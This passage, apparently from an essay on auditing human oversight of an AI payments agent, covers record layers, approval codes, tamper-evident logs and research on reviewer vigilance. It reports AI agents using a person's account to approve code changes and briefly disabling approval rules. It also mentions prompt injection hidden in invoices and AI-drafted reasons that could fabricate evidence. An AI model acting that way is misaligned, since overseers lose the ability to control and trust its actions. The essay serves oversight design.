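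| Deferred aircraft defect | The fault | Conditions in the equipment list | The repair deadline | The mechanic who signs |
| Controllers' handling of Flight 188 | No standard entry for a missed check-in | Five minutes | None in practice | Unclear during handovers |

Naming a person matters even when everyone involved is conscientious. In *Understanding Nursing Staff Perspectives on Fluid Balance Charting*, a staff member at a Nordic hospital said of recording patients' fluids that "it's everyone's job, so it easily becomes nobody's job". A similar problem arose with Flight 188, because several controllers and managers each had reason to think a colleague was dealing with it.

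The ward checks have all four features, but staff still made false entries. A well-designed form clarifies what a person is claiming without ensuring that it is true. In the cases described above, other evidence, such as camera footage or the nurse's own testimony, revealed what had happened. Records of deferred defects are less vulnerable to this problem because the broken part stays on the aircraft, where the next crew or mechanic can inspect it.

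### Where the comparison with an agent fails

An airliner might have a few deferred defects at once, and a doctor may spend several minutes on a note about one patient. The payments agent sends 950 unflagged payments a week. If the reviewer spent two minutes on a note about each, the notes would take almost 32 hours of a 40-hour week.

The ward checks are closer in volume to the agent's log. A patient on 15-minute observations needs 96 entries a day, so ten such patients need 960, about as many as the unflagged payments in a week. Staff falsified the ward records, which is discouraging because they are the medical records most like the agent's log.

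Another problem is that an agent's actions can become irreversible before a scheduled review. The lung patient's doctor can wait six months because a small spot usually changes slowly, and the next scan may still come in time for treatment. A bank transfer can become irreversible within seconds, so a note to review it on Friday would not protect the money. An expiry date makes more sense for a continuing permission, such as letting the agent pay a new account, than for a single completed payment. The hour and 17 minutes of Flight 188 would also matter more with an agent. If a fault made the agent send one payment a second, it could send 4,620 in that time, more than it normally sends in four weeks.

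An equipment list also depends on knowing in advance what can break. Engineers have studied how an aircraft's parts fail, but an agent can make mistakes that nobody thought to list, and an update to its underlying model can change which mistakes it makes. A signature would not distinguish one decision from another as it does in a technical log, because the same reviewer's name would appear beside all 4,000 payments.

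## Designing the record for an AI agent

The payments company can't write a useful note on each of the 4,000 payments, but software can record what happened each time. The reviewer then only has to write a note where human judgment was involved. This suggests a record with four layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Entries in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trace | What the agent did and what the reviewer's screen showed | 4,000 |
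| Dispositions | The outcome of each flagged payment, with a reason | 200 |
| Periodic statements | What the reviewer watched and did not watch | 4 |
| Standing justifications | Why a class of payments goes unreviewed, with an owner and an expiry date | Perhaps 6 |

### What goes into each layer

Software records the trace without any effort from the reviewer. For each payment, it stores what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided (if anything) and what the system then did. The Spanish guidance recommends recording the proposed and final actions, but a decision can fail to take effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user of a spacecraft control system selects "Reject" and the workflow submits the command anyway, so a log that ended with the user's selection would wrongly indicate that the command was stopped.

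The trace also needs a copy of what the screen displayed. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved. Its design links each approval to a fixed copy of the evidence, the version of the policy in force, the reviewer and the time. A separate component compares the action with the approval before the action runs. If the agent changed the account number after the reviewer approved a payment, the component would find the mismatch and stop the payment. The design was tested by reconstructing such records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that the design is feasible but does not show that it works better than existing approval systems.

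For the 3,800 unflagged payments, the trace can show only that the feed displayed a payment while the reviewer was logged in. The reviewer has to supply the rest, in a short weekly statement such as this:

> In week 2, 38 of the 950 unflagged payments were above €10,000. I looked at 33 of these and stopped none. The other five went out on Thursday afternoon, when I was at a training course and nobody covered for me. I did not look at the 912 smaller payments. The feed failed for 50 minutes on Tuesday.

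The last sentence is probably the most valuable, because a log of interventions would not show it. The company can check some of the other claims, such as when the reviewer was logged in, against the trace.

The 912 smaller payments still need a recorded reason for going unwatched, but one reason can cover a whole class of them. OpenAI does something similar with its coding agent, Codex. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes rules that let certain commands run without approval, each with a line of justification, such as "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." The published examples have no owner or expiry date, so a rule could stay in force after nobody remembers why it exists.

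Bindschaedler and colleagues would require more of any rule that skips human review. It must define which cases it covers, what automatic checks apply to them, which failures those checks would miss, and how to undo a mistake. A standing justification for some of the payments could read:

> Payments under €500 to suppliers whose bank details have stayed the same for a year go out without individual review, up to €2,000 per supplier per week. The monitor compares the amount with the purchase order and the account number with the contract. Nobody checks whether the goods arrived. If a payment is wrong, we deduct it from the supplier's next invoice. The head of accounts payable owns this decision, which expires on 30 June, or earlier if the agent's underlying model changes.

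The weekly cap guards against an invoice being split into many small payments. The expiry date works like the repair deadline for an aircraft defect. After 30 June, these payments need approval again unless the owner renews the justification. The system should warn the owner well in advance. Otherwise, hundreds of extra payments could arrive in the reviewer's queue on 1 July, and the reviewer would be tempted to approve them without reading them.

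### A weak and a strong entry

The record needs the most detail about how a flagged payment was resolved. Suppose the monitor flags an €18,400 payment to a supplier, Norda Packaging, because the supplier's account number changed two days earlier, and the reviewer approves the payment. Here are two possible entries for that decision.

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Payment to Norda | Pay €18,400 for invoice 2207 to the account ending 4417 |
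| Information displayed | Blank | Invoice, old and new account numbers, warning about the change; contract not shown |
| Time available | Blank | Request arrived 10:02, due to expire 14:00; opened 10:20, approved 10:31 |
| Threshold for intervening | Blank | Reject unless the supplier confirms the change on a phone number we already had |
| Evidence checked | "Checked" | Called the number in the 2024 contract at 10:24; their accounts manager read out the new account number |
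| Reason | "No concerns" | The supplier confirmed the account, and the amount matches the purchase order |
| What would have changed the decision | Blank | No answer, or a different account number |
| Identity and authority | Shared team login | M. Keller, own login, may approve up to €25,000 |

The strong entry would pass the auditors' reconstruction test, because an outsider could follow what Keller did and compare it with the phone records. Keller needs to write only the evidence, the reason and what would have changed the decision. Software can fill in the proposed action, the information displayed, the times and Keller's authority, and the threshold can come from the company's written procedure.

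That last field resembles the threshold, but it concerns one payment, while the threshold is a rule the company sets in advance for all changed accounts. Another reviewer might write "an invoice for goods we never ordered", which the rule about phone calls doesn't cover. A reviewer can invent an answer, but it still commits them, because if Keller later approves a payment after nobody answered the phone, an auditor can ask why.

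The entry should also allow for later corrections. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any subsequent correction. If Norda complains in April that the money never arrived, the company can add this to the March entry without changing the original. Under the paper's categories, the case would then count as a machine error the reviewer accepted, rather than one the reviewer corrected or a correct output the reviewer needlessly changed.

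Designers often put more effort into recording changes than approvals. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for exchanges between people and agents, calls the override its most distinctive event. Its override record keeps the original version, the exact changes, the reviewer, the rationale, the relevant policies and the time. An approval without changes needs most of the same information, and arguably more explanation, because there is no edit to suggest what the reviewer was thinking.

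### What written reasons cost

If each written reason takes two minutes, writing reasons for the 200 flagged payments takes just under 7 hours over four weeks, and writing them for all 4,000 payments takes about 133 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours in four weeks, which would leave 27 hours for looking at the payments themselves, or 24 seconds for each.

The layered record takes much less time. Four weekly statements at 15 minutes each add an hour. If each of six standing justifications takes an hour to write or renew every quarter, they add about two hours per four weeks. Writing reasons for another 20 randomly chosen payments adds 40 minutes. The total is a little over 10 hours, or about 6% of the reviewer's time.

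These figures cover only the time spent writing the records. If checking each flagged payment also takes eight minutes of phone calls and contract searches, that adds about 27 hours. The company should be paying for these checks anyway. If it isn't, a record that makes the missing checks obvious may be the first sign.

The monitor's 50 flags a week are a starting point for deciding which payments need a written reason, but the decision also depends on how much the company could lose and whether it could get the money back. Suppose a €300 payment to a long-standing supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the company would recover half the money. The expected loss is €0.15. If the €18,400 payment has a 1 in 100 chance of being fraudulent and the company would recover nothing, the expected loss is €184. The two minutes a reviewer spends writing a reason might cost €1. If writing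 a reason prevented one in 20 such losses, it would save an average of €9.20 on the larger payment and less than a cent on the smaller one.

Published designs use similar criteria. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those that run automatically, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires a named approval and a recorded justification only for the most serious or least reversible actions, not for routine lookups.

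The two designs differ in who does the sorting. The cybersecurity design leaves it to the main agent, which must log its reasons. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request should not make the final decision on risk level, because that content could trick it into choosing a low one. AWS's position is more convincing, at least for payments, because invoices come from outsiders and a fraudster could hide an instruction in one. Such an instruction would not affect a fixed rule about amounts and account changes.

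Anyone who learns a fixed rule can stay below its threshold. To counter this, the company can have software pick five of the week's 950 unflagged payments at random after they have gone out, and ask the reviewer to account for each. If an agent split one invoice into 40 small payments in the same week, the sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer must be able to answer "not watched" without penalty, or the company will mostly collect invented reasons.

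### Timeouts, blanket approvals and absences

Some payments go out without anyone deciding on them at that moment. The trace needs a separate code for each way this can happen.

| Code | What happened | What to store with it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed out | Nobody answered before the deadline | Whether anyone opened the request, and whether the system blocked or released the payment |
| Blanket approval | An earlier approval for the whole session let the payment through | Who gave that approval, when, for what and until when |
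| No overseer | Nobody was on duty | When the absence began and ended, and who should have been there |
| Feed failed | The reviewer could not see the payment | The time of the last good update, and whether the stop button still worked |

If the system stores timeouts, failed feeds, reviewer absences and blanket approvals all as "approved", the company loses the information it needs to fix them. Frequent timeouts may mean that it needs more reviewers, while a failed feed needs an engineer. An absence needs someone to cover the shift, and a blanket approval may be too broad.

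Suppose the company recodes its records for the four weeks and finds that the reviewer answered only 171 of the 200 flagged payments. Another 14 timed out and went through, and 15 fell under a blanket approval. Of the 3,800 unflagged payments, 820 went out while nobody was on duty and 80 while the feed was down. The number of interventions is still zero, but for 929 of the 4,000 payments, either nobody was in a position to intervene or nobody had made a decision about that payment.

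A failed feed is easy to miss because a frozen screen can look like a period with no payments. The feed should send a regular signal even during such periods, and the system should log a failure when the signal stops. At about 24 unflagged payments an hour, a 50-minute failure hides about 20.

Existing tools separate some of these states and merge others. According to Anthropic's documentation on monitoring Claude Code, the log of permission decisions uses the code "config" whenever the software decides without prompting the user. The entry does not show whether the decision came from a company policy, a user's saved rule, the current permission mode or an earlier approval for the session. The same code covers permission prompts that failed. Before version 2.1.216, the software logged those failures as rejections by the user, so the record could include human interventions that never happened.

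Claude Code records both a single approval and an approval of file edits for the rest of the session as "user_temporary". In an ordinary interactive session, only the user's choice gets this code, and later edits appear as "config". In sessions run through Anthropic's developer toolkit, the later edits also appear as "user_temporary", so a user who approved edits once could leave 300 entries that each look like a separate decision. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode separately, so an auditor can at least find when someone switched on automatic approval for everything.

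Codex's event list records approval for the session as a separate value. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also distinguishes "Denied", "Aborted" and "Timed out" when a second AI model reviews requests in the user's place, and an action that times out does not run. Exporting these logs is off by default, so a company that never changed the setting might not collect them.

Conditional approvals also need their own code in the record. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an engineer at the London startup Bashi AI who approved two agent-written code changes "with one precondition". GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the precondition being met. If the payments reviewer writes "fine once the signed letter arrives", the system should hold the payment until the letter arrives.

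### Protecting the record

An entry is most reliable if the reviewer writes it when making the decision. The server should timestamp each entry, and late additions should carry their own date, as in an audit file. A reviewer who forgot to write a reason on Monday can still add one on Wednesday, but the record should show that it was added late.

A hash chain is a common protection against later editing. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone changes entry 57, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 58. They could also recompute every later fingerprint, so an outside party, such as the company's auditor, should regularly receive the latest one. A rewritten chain would then not match the auditor's copy.

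A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the company's mail system delivered four. The log passes every check because its three entries are intact. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain on the log kept by an agent's own software caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. For the payments company, the bank's statement can serve as the outside log.

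Zhao also proposes deciding in advance which records would settle a claim. For example, a company might claim that a person approved every flagged payment in March. If the approval log is complete, a single flagged payment with no approval contradicts the claim. If the company lost an hour of the log, the claim is undecidable for that hour, and an auditor should report neither a violation nor a clean result. Supporting the claim is hardest because the company must show that its records cover every flagged payment.

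The approval log is also only as reliable as the link between an account and a person. At Bashi AI, every change to the main version of the product needed approval from an account other than its author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes met this requirement, not counting routine updates by a bot. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but did not record which, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 approvals reflect a human decision.

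The agents' access to that account also let them change the approval rules. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, let one change through and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji now recommends giving agents their own identities and allowing only people to approve changes or alter the protections. The payments company should do the same, and its trace should include every change to the monitor's thresholds and to the approval rules.

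### Reasons drafted by an AI system

An AI system could write all 200 reasons in seconds, which would save most of the time calculated above but would probably remove most of the benefit. One of Manji's engineers reported using AI agents to read code changes, run tests and draft reviews, then checking the findings and the final text. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may well have checked them properly, but a long, specific comment is no longer evidence that a person spent time on a decision.

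In the forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Remy Wehrung expects companies to rely on AI agents to collect evidence of oversight, because people can't do it at scale. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that agents can verify that an oversight step took place but can't supply the person's reasons if nobody captured them. Both seem right. Software should collect the times and screens, but if it adds a reason the reviewer never had, the record is false, even if that reason fits the payment.

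A machine-written summary of the payment is easier to defend than a machine-written reason for approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe agent requests when they could see the relevant evidence. Turning that evidence into a statement of the likely consequence was associated with faster decisions and a further drop in unsafe approvals, though the size of that further drop was very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the statement also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only a log. The paper warns that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and it has not yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error. It therefore requires the summary to link every claim to evidence and to show where evidence is missing.

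*DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, makes reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's. The payments company could also have Keller enter the evidence and the reason before an AI system comments on them. This takes longer than accepting a draft, but it leaves two separate opinions to compare.

If the company does let the AI system draft entries, it should label the drafts, keep both the draft and the final text, and record how long the reviewer had the draft open. It should never let the system fill in the evidence field for something that happened outside the software. A system trained on past entries might write "new account confirmed by phone" because that is the usual reason. If Keller accepted this without calling anyone, the company would have a detailed and convincing record of a phone call that never took place, which is worse than an entry that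 says only "No concerns."

### What published guidance leaves out

AWS has the most detailed platform guidance on approval logs. It recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and response, the operation, the decision, the rationale and any escalation. The system should store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and should usually block the operation if nobody responds. AWS also allows reviewers to approve a routine pattern of operations once, but says each such approval should be narrow and revocable, and riskier ones should be forbidden or reconfirmed at set intervals. An approval with these limits comes close to a standing justification with an expiry date.

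AWS's list of fields omits the evidence the reviewer checked, the threshold for refusing, and what would have changed the decision. A rationale of "looks fine" would satisfy it. The gap is larger for actions that go ahead while an operator receives a notice. AWS calls for a log of every oversight decision, but an operator who ignores the notice makes no decision, so the guidance doesn't require a record of whether the operator read it. A similar gap affects most of the payments company's 4,000 payments.

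The 2026 Singapore Consensus has similar strengths and omissions. Its companion report on agents recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected, and protecting the logs against tampering. It also notes that logs can contain sensitive data and so need protection from intruders, which would apply to stored screenshots showing bank details. The report describes recorded human approvals and warns about approval fatigue. But its practical guidance on auditability and human oversight does not recommend recording the plans the overseer rejected, what the overseer looked at, or when nobody was watching.

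The omission matters because the companion report also suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The payments company could cite four weeks without an intervention as evidence. Without separate codes for absences and failed feeds, the people deciding whether to relax the requirements would not know that 900 of the payments had gone out unseen.

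## Whether quiet overseers are paying attention

Once the payments company has recoded its log, it can set aside the 900 unflagged payments that went out while the reviewer was away or the feed was down. When the other 2,900 went out, the reviewer was logged in and could have pressed the stop button, but the trace doesn't show whether they were watching. Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events since the 1940s, and have found that they often start missing more of them within half an hour.

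### Watching for something rare

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate a radar screen. Observers watched a pointer move in regular jumps, like a clock hand, and had to report occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

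According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The payments company would therefore probably gain more from moving the reviewer to other work every hour than from sending a memo about staying alert. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, also found that regular feedback helped, though how much depended on people's cognitive ability. Feedback is hard to give on real payments, however, because the faults a reviewer misses may never be found.

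Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Some think that watching is so demanding that it uses up mental resources, in which case the reviewer needs rest. Others think it is so dull that the reviewer's mind wanders, in which case a more engaging task would help more. In some newer theories, a person's mental resources stay constant. According to one, people gradually lose control over where those resources go. According to another, people keep weighing the task, often unconsciously, against other things they could be doing, so a reviewer who hasn't seen a faulty payment for a month has little reason to keep paying attention to the feed.

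Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the evidence. But they point to recent studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline in vigilance, which would be hard to explain if people had run out of mental resources.

A fall in detections can also have different causes. Suppose a reviewer stops six of ten suspicious payments in the first hour but three of ten in the third. They may have become worse at telling suspicious payments from good ones, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. They may still tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before stopping a payment. Or they may have looked away for part of the third hour.

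Researchers try to separate these explanations by also counting false alarms, which here would be good payments that the reviewer stopped by mistake. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence stops fewer payments of both kinds, while one who has lost sensitivity stops fewer bad payments without a matching fall in false alarms. When false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, so wanting stronger evidence looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute over this problem that has lasted since the 1960s. The payments company can't use this method at all, because its reviewer has stopped nothing and so there are no correct stops or false alarms to compare.

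The caution may even be reasonable. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports one explanation, that observers at first expect too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. A payments reviewer who expected one bad payment in 20 and has seen none for weeks might become reluctant to press the stop button while still reading every line.

It is uncertain how well any of this applies to a payments desk. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decrement arises mostly because laboratory experiments impose an artificial watch on people. They also cite a study that found no decline in sensitivity among people searching mammograms for cancer, where the stakes are much higher. But they cite evidence against Hancock too, including declines among drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance and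 military monitoring.

The payments feed is also much slower than most laboratory tasks. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three typical curves from experiments with about 30 targets an hour, and the feed carries fewer payments than that, faulty or not. The reviewer has time to read each payment but may go months without seeing a faulty one.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Researchers call a related problem complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that definitions generally include two elements: a person monitors an automated system less often than they should, and failures follow. By that definition, a reviewer who barely glanced at 2,900 payments in a month would not be complacent if every payment was good, even though the same habit can let a bad payment through later.

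Complacency is more likely when the automation is highly reliable. In one experiment the same paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Improving the payments agent could therefore make its reviewer less likely to catch the remaining faults.

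Having other tasks makes the problem worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. The payments reviewer also handles 50 flagged payments a week, and can hardly watch the feed while on the phone to a supplier about one of them. Giving the feed to a second person would remove that conflict, but Mackworth's observers got worse even though they had only one task.

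Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied what people do while supervising reliable automation by observing experienced signallers for 90 minutes at a time in four UK rail signalling centres. Software there sets the routes for trains, and the signaller steps in when the software seems likely to choose badly. The researchers recorded monitoring as active if the signaller sat up and passive if they sat back. They put reading a newspaper, making tea and chatting about unrelated matters in a separate category. A log of interventions would not distinguish between these behaviours.

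The signallers behaved quite differently even under very similar workstation conditions. Those who intervened at different rates also differed in some aspects of their trust in the automation. The number of interventions therefore depends partly on who is watching, so two payments reviewers could produce different logs from the same 4,000 payments. A signaller can sit back and still be thinking, so posture is only a rough guide to attention.

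### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how oversight of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

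Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which they may also have learned to recognise. If this interpretation is right, a user who has switched off the prompts may be overseeing the agent at least as well as one who answers every prompt.

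The figures also allow a less flattering interpretation, because many interruptions have little to do with catching a fault. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Turns without prompts may also run longer, giving users more time to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may always have worked differently from those who gave up after 20.

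Both readings could be true of different users. The rise in interruptions is good evidence that some experienced users are watching at least some of the time. It doesn't show that they catch a larger share of the agent's faults, because Anthropic did not measure how many faults there were. It also gives little information about the roughly 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

A fall in interventions can be just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

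Approval rates have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The contrast suggests that users read plans more carefully than single commands, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most single commands are routine.

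### Checking without finding the fault

A laboratory experiment can show how many faults people miss, which usage data can't, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed those checks despite a defect in the other two. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart and breathing signals, while software recorded their typing, tests and messages to the agent.

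Participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks, but the checks varied in usefulness. In 23 tasks they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five they looked into a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Of those 35, they did not see what the evidence meant in five, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

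A payments reviewer could fail in the same way. They might open the invoice, match the amount to the purchase order and confirm that the supplier exists without noticing that the account number had changed. All three checks would appear in the log, even though none of them could have caught the fraud.

The researchers then compared the tasks in which participants fixed the hidden defect with those in which they didn't.

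| Average for each task | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Own rating of thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Own rating of confidence, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Own rating of confidence, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Times per minute the gaze settled on something | 147 | 167 |

Time on task separates the two groups well, but some of the difference may arise because participants who find a defect then have to fix it and test the repair.

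More surprisingly, participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded. Cursor movement and keystroke rate did not distinguish successes from failures. Someone who is reading code, rechecking the requirements or thinking of a case that might break the program doesn't need to type, so a company that treated an idle keyboard as inattention might reprimand careful reviewers. But a person who is waiting for the agent to reply or looking at their phone doesn't type either, so an idle keyboard is not evidence of care on its own.

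Confidence was high in 79% of the misses, so it was almost useless as a warning. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two hidden defects, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

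Gaze was even less reliable. Across all participants, it settled less often in successful tasks, but among those same 16 people it settled more often when they succeeded. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures.

Participants succeeded in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Programming skill also seemed to matter, since beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that knowing accounting is more important for a payments reviewer than knowing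 the agent.

An obvious failure may also make people more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

The experiment has other limits. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two thirds of the tasks, far more often than a company would tolerate from an agent that sends payments. This probably made participants more suspicious than someone who has just approved 200 good payments in a row.

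### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

The experiment measured people over a single session. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about months or years of such work. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the skills that oversight requires, because a person who mostly approves finished work gets less practice in doing the work, questioning it and looking for evidence. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the rare difficult cases while taking away their practice on ordinary ones. A payments reviewer who no longer prepares any payments might forget what a normal invoice from a particular supplier looks like.

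Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, which they have not measured in a deployed agent. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. The paper replies that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. It adds that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Neither point shows that adaptation will fail. The experienced Claude Code users have clearly changed how they oversee the agent, but whether they have adapted or become neglectful depends on how many faults they catch.

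Another objection is that better explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. Their reply is more convincing than the objection because, in five of the failures in the coding experiment, participants had the revealing result in front of them and did not understand it.

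They answer the objection that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has shown this yet and that current rules require oversight anyway.

### Signs of attention in a log

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could monitor review time, the rate of disagreement with the agent, and requests for more evidence. The coding experiment adds gaze and self-report. A worrying result on any of these measures can have an innocent explanation, and a reassuring one can be misleading.

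| Trace | Warning sign | What else could produce it | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Complex payments take no longer than simple ones | The reviewer has become quicker, or checked the supplier earlier | The payment stayed open during a coffee break |
| Disagreement | The reviewer rejects fewer payments | The agent has improved | The reviewer rejects harmless payments to look careful |
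| Requests for evidence | The reviewer stops opening contracts | The screen now shows the relevant page | The reviewer opens the contract without reading it |
| Gaze | The reviewer's eyes leave the screen | The reviewer is reading a paper contract | The reviewer looks at the number without comparing it |
| Self-report | The reviewer reports less thorough checks | The reviewer has become more honest | The reviewer always reports 5 out of 5 |

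Review time is easy to collect, since the trace already records when the reviewer opened and approved each payment. It is most useful when compared with the difficulty of the payment. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds on a repeat payment of €300 and also 20 seconds on a payment of €80,000 to a new supplier with three invoices, somebody should ask why. A monthly average of 40 seconds would hide this.

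The disagreement rate is the weakest of the three in a quiet period. It is already zero, so it can't fall further, and the company can't tell whether zero is too low without knowing how many payments were faulty.

Requests for evidence seem the most promising measure, provided that the company looks at what the reviewer requested and doesn't just count the requests. When an account number has changed, it matters whether the reviewer opened the contract or phoned the supplier before approving, not how many times they opened the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing", but this measure is their own proposal. The coding experiment supports it only indirectly, by showing that relevant checks mattered more than activity in general.

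Gaze tracking is probably not worth using for payments, because the results were inconsistent even with special glasses in a laboratory. Self-reports take little effort, and the company could add a thoroughness rating to some of the reviewer's entries. It should compare each rating with the same reviewer's usual one and ignore differences between reviewers.

### Surveillance and gaming

These traces are also a form of workplace surveillance. A company might collect review times to see when reviewers need a break, then use them to decide who gets a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave open how best to handle it.

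The company can reduce the problem by collecting less. It needs the times of approvals for its audit trail anyway, but it doesn't need eye movements or heart rates. It could also let reviewers see their own figures, give managers only team totals, and agree in writing that a bad week leads to a break or a second reviewer rather than a warning. This is only a partial answer, because the individual data would still exist, a new manager could change the policy, and the totals for a team of one would be that reviewer's own figures.

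The other objection is that people will learn to produce whatever the company measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the company requires at least 60 seconds for each review, the reviewer can open a payment, look out of the window for a minute and click "approve". Drivers already do something similar. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that some cars check that the driver is attentive by measuring force on the steering wheel, which drivers can fool by placing an object on the wheel.

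A trace is harder to game when faking it takes as much work as doing the check. A reviewer who has to type the account number from the supplier's contract must at least find the contract, whereas anyone can add review time by leaving a window open. Not setting targets also helps, because reviewers have less reason to inflate their review time if it only prompts a conversation than if it determines their pay.

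Some measures don't depend on the traces. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and not assigning oversight to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. The payments company could start by not judging the reviewer on how quickly the queue empties.

### When asking about everything lets more through

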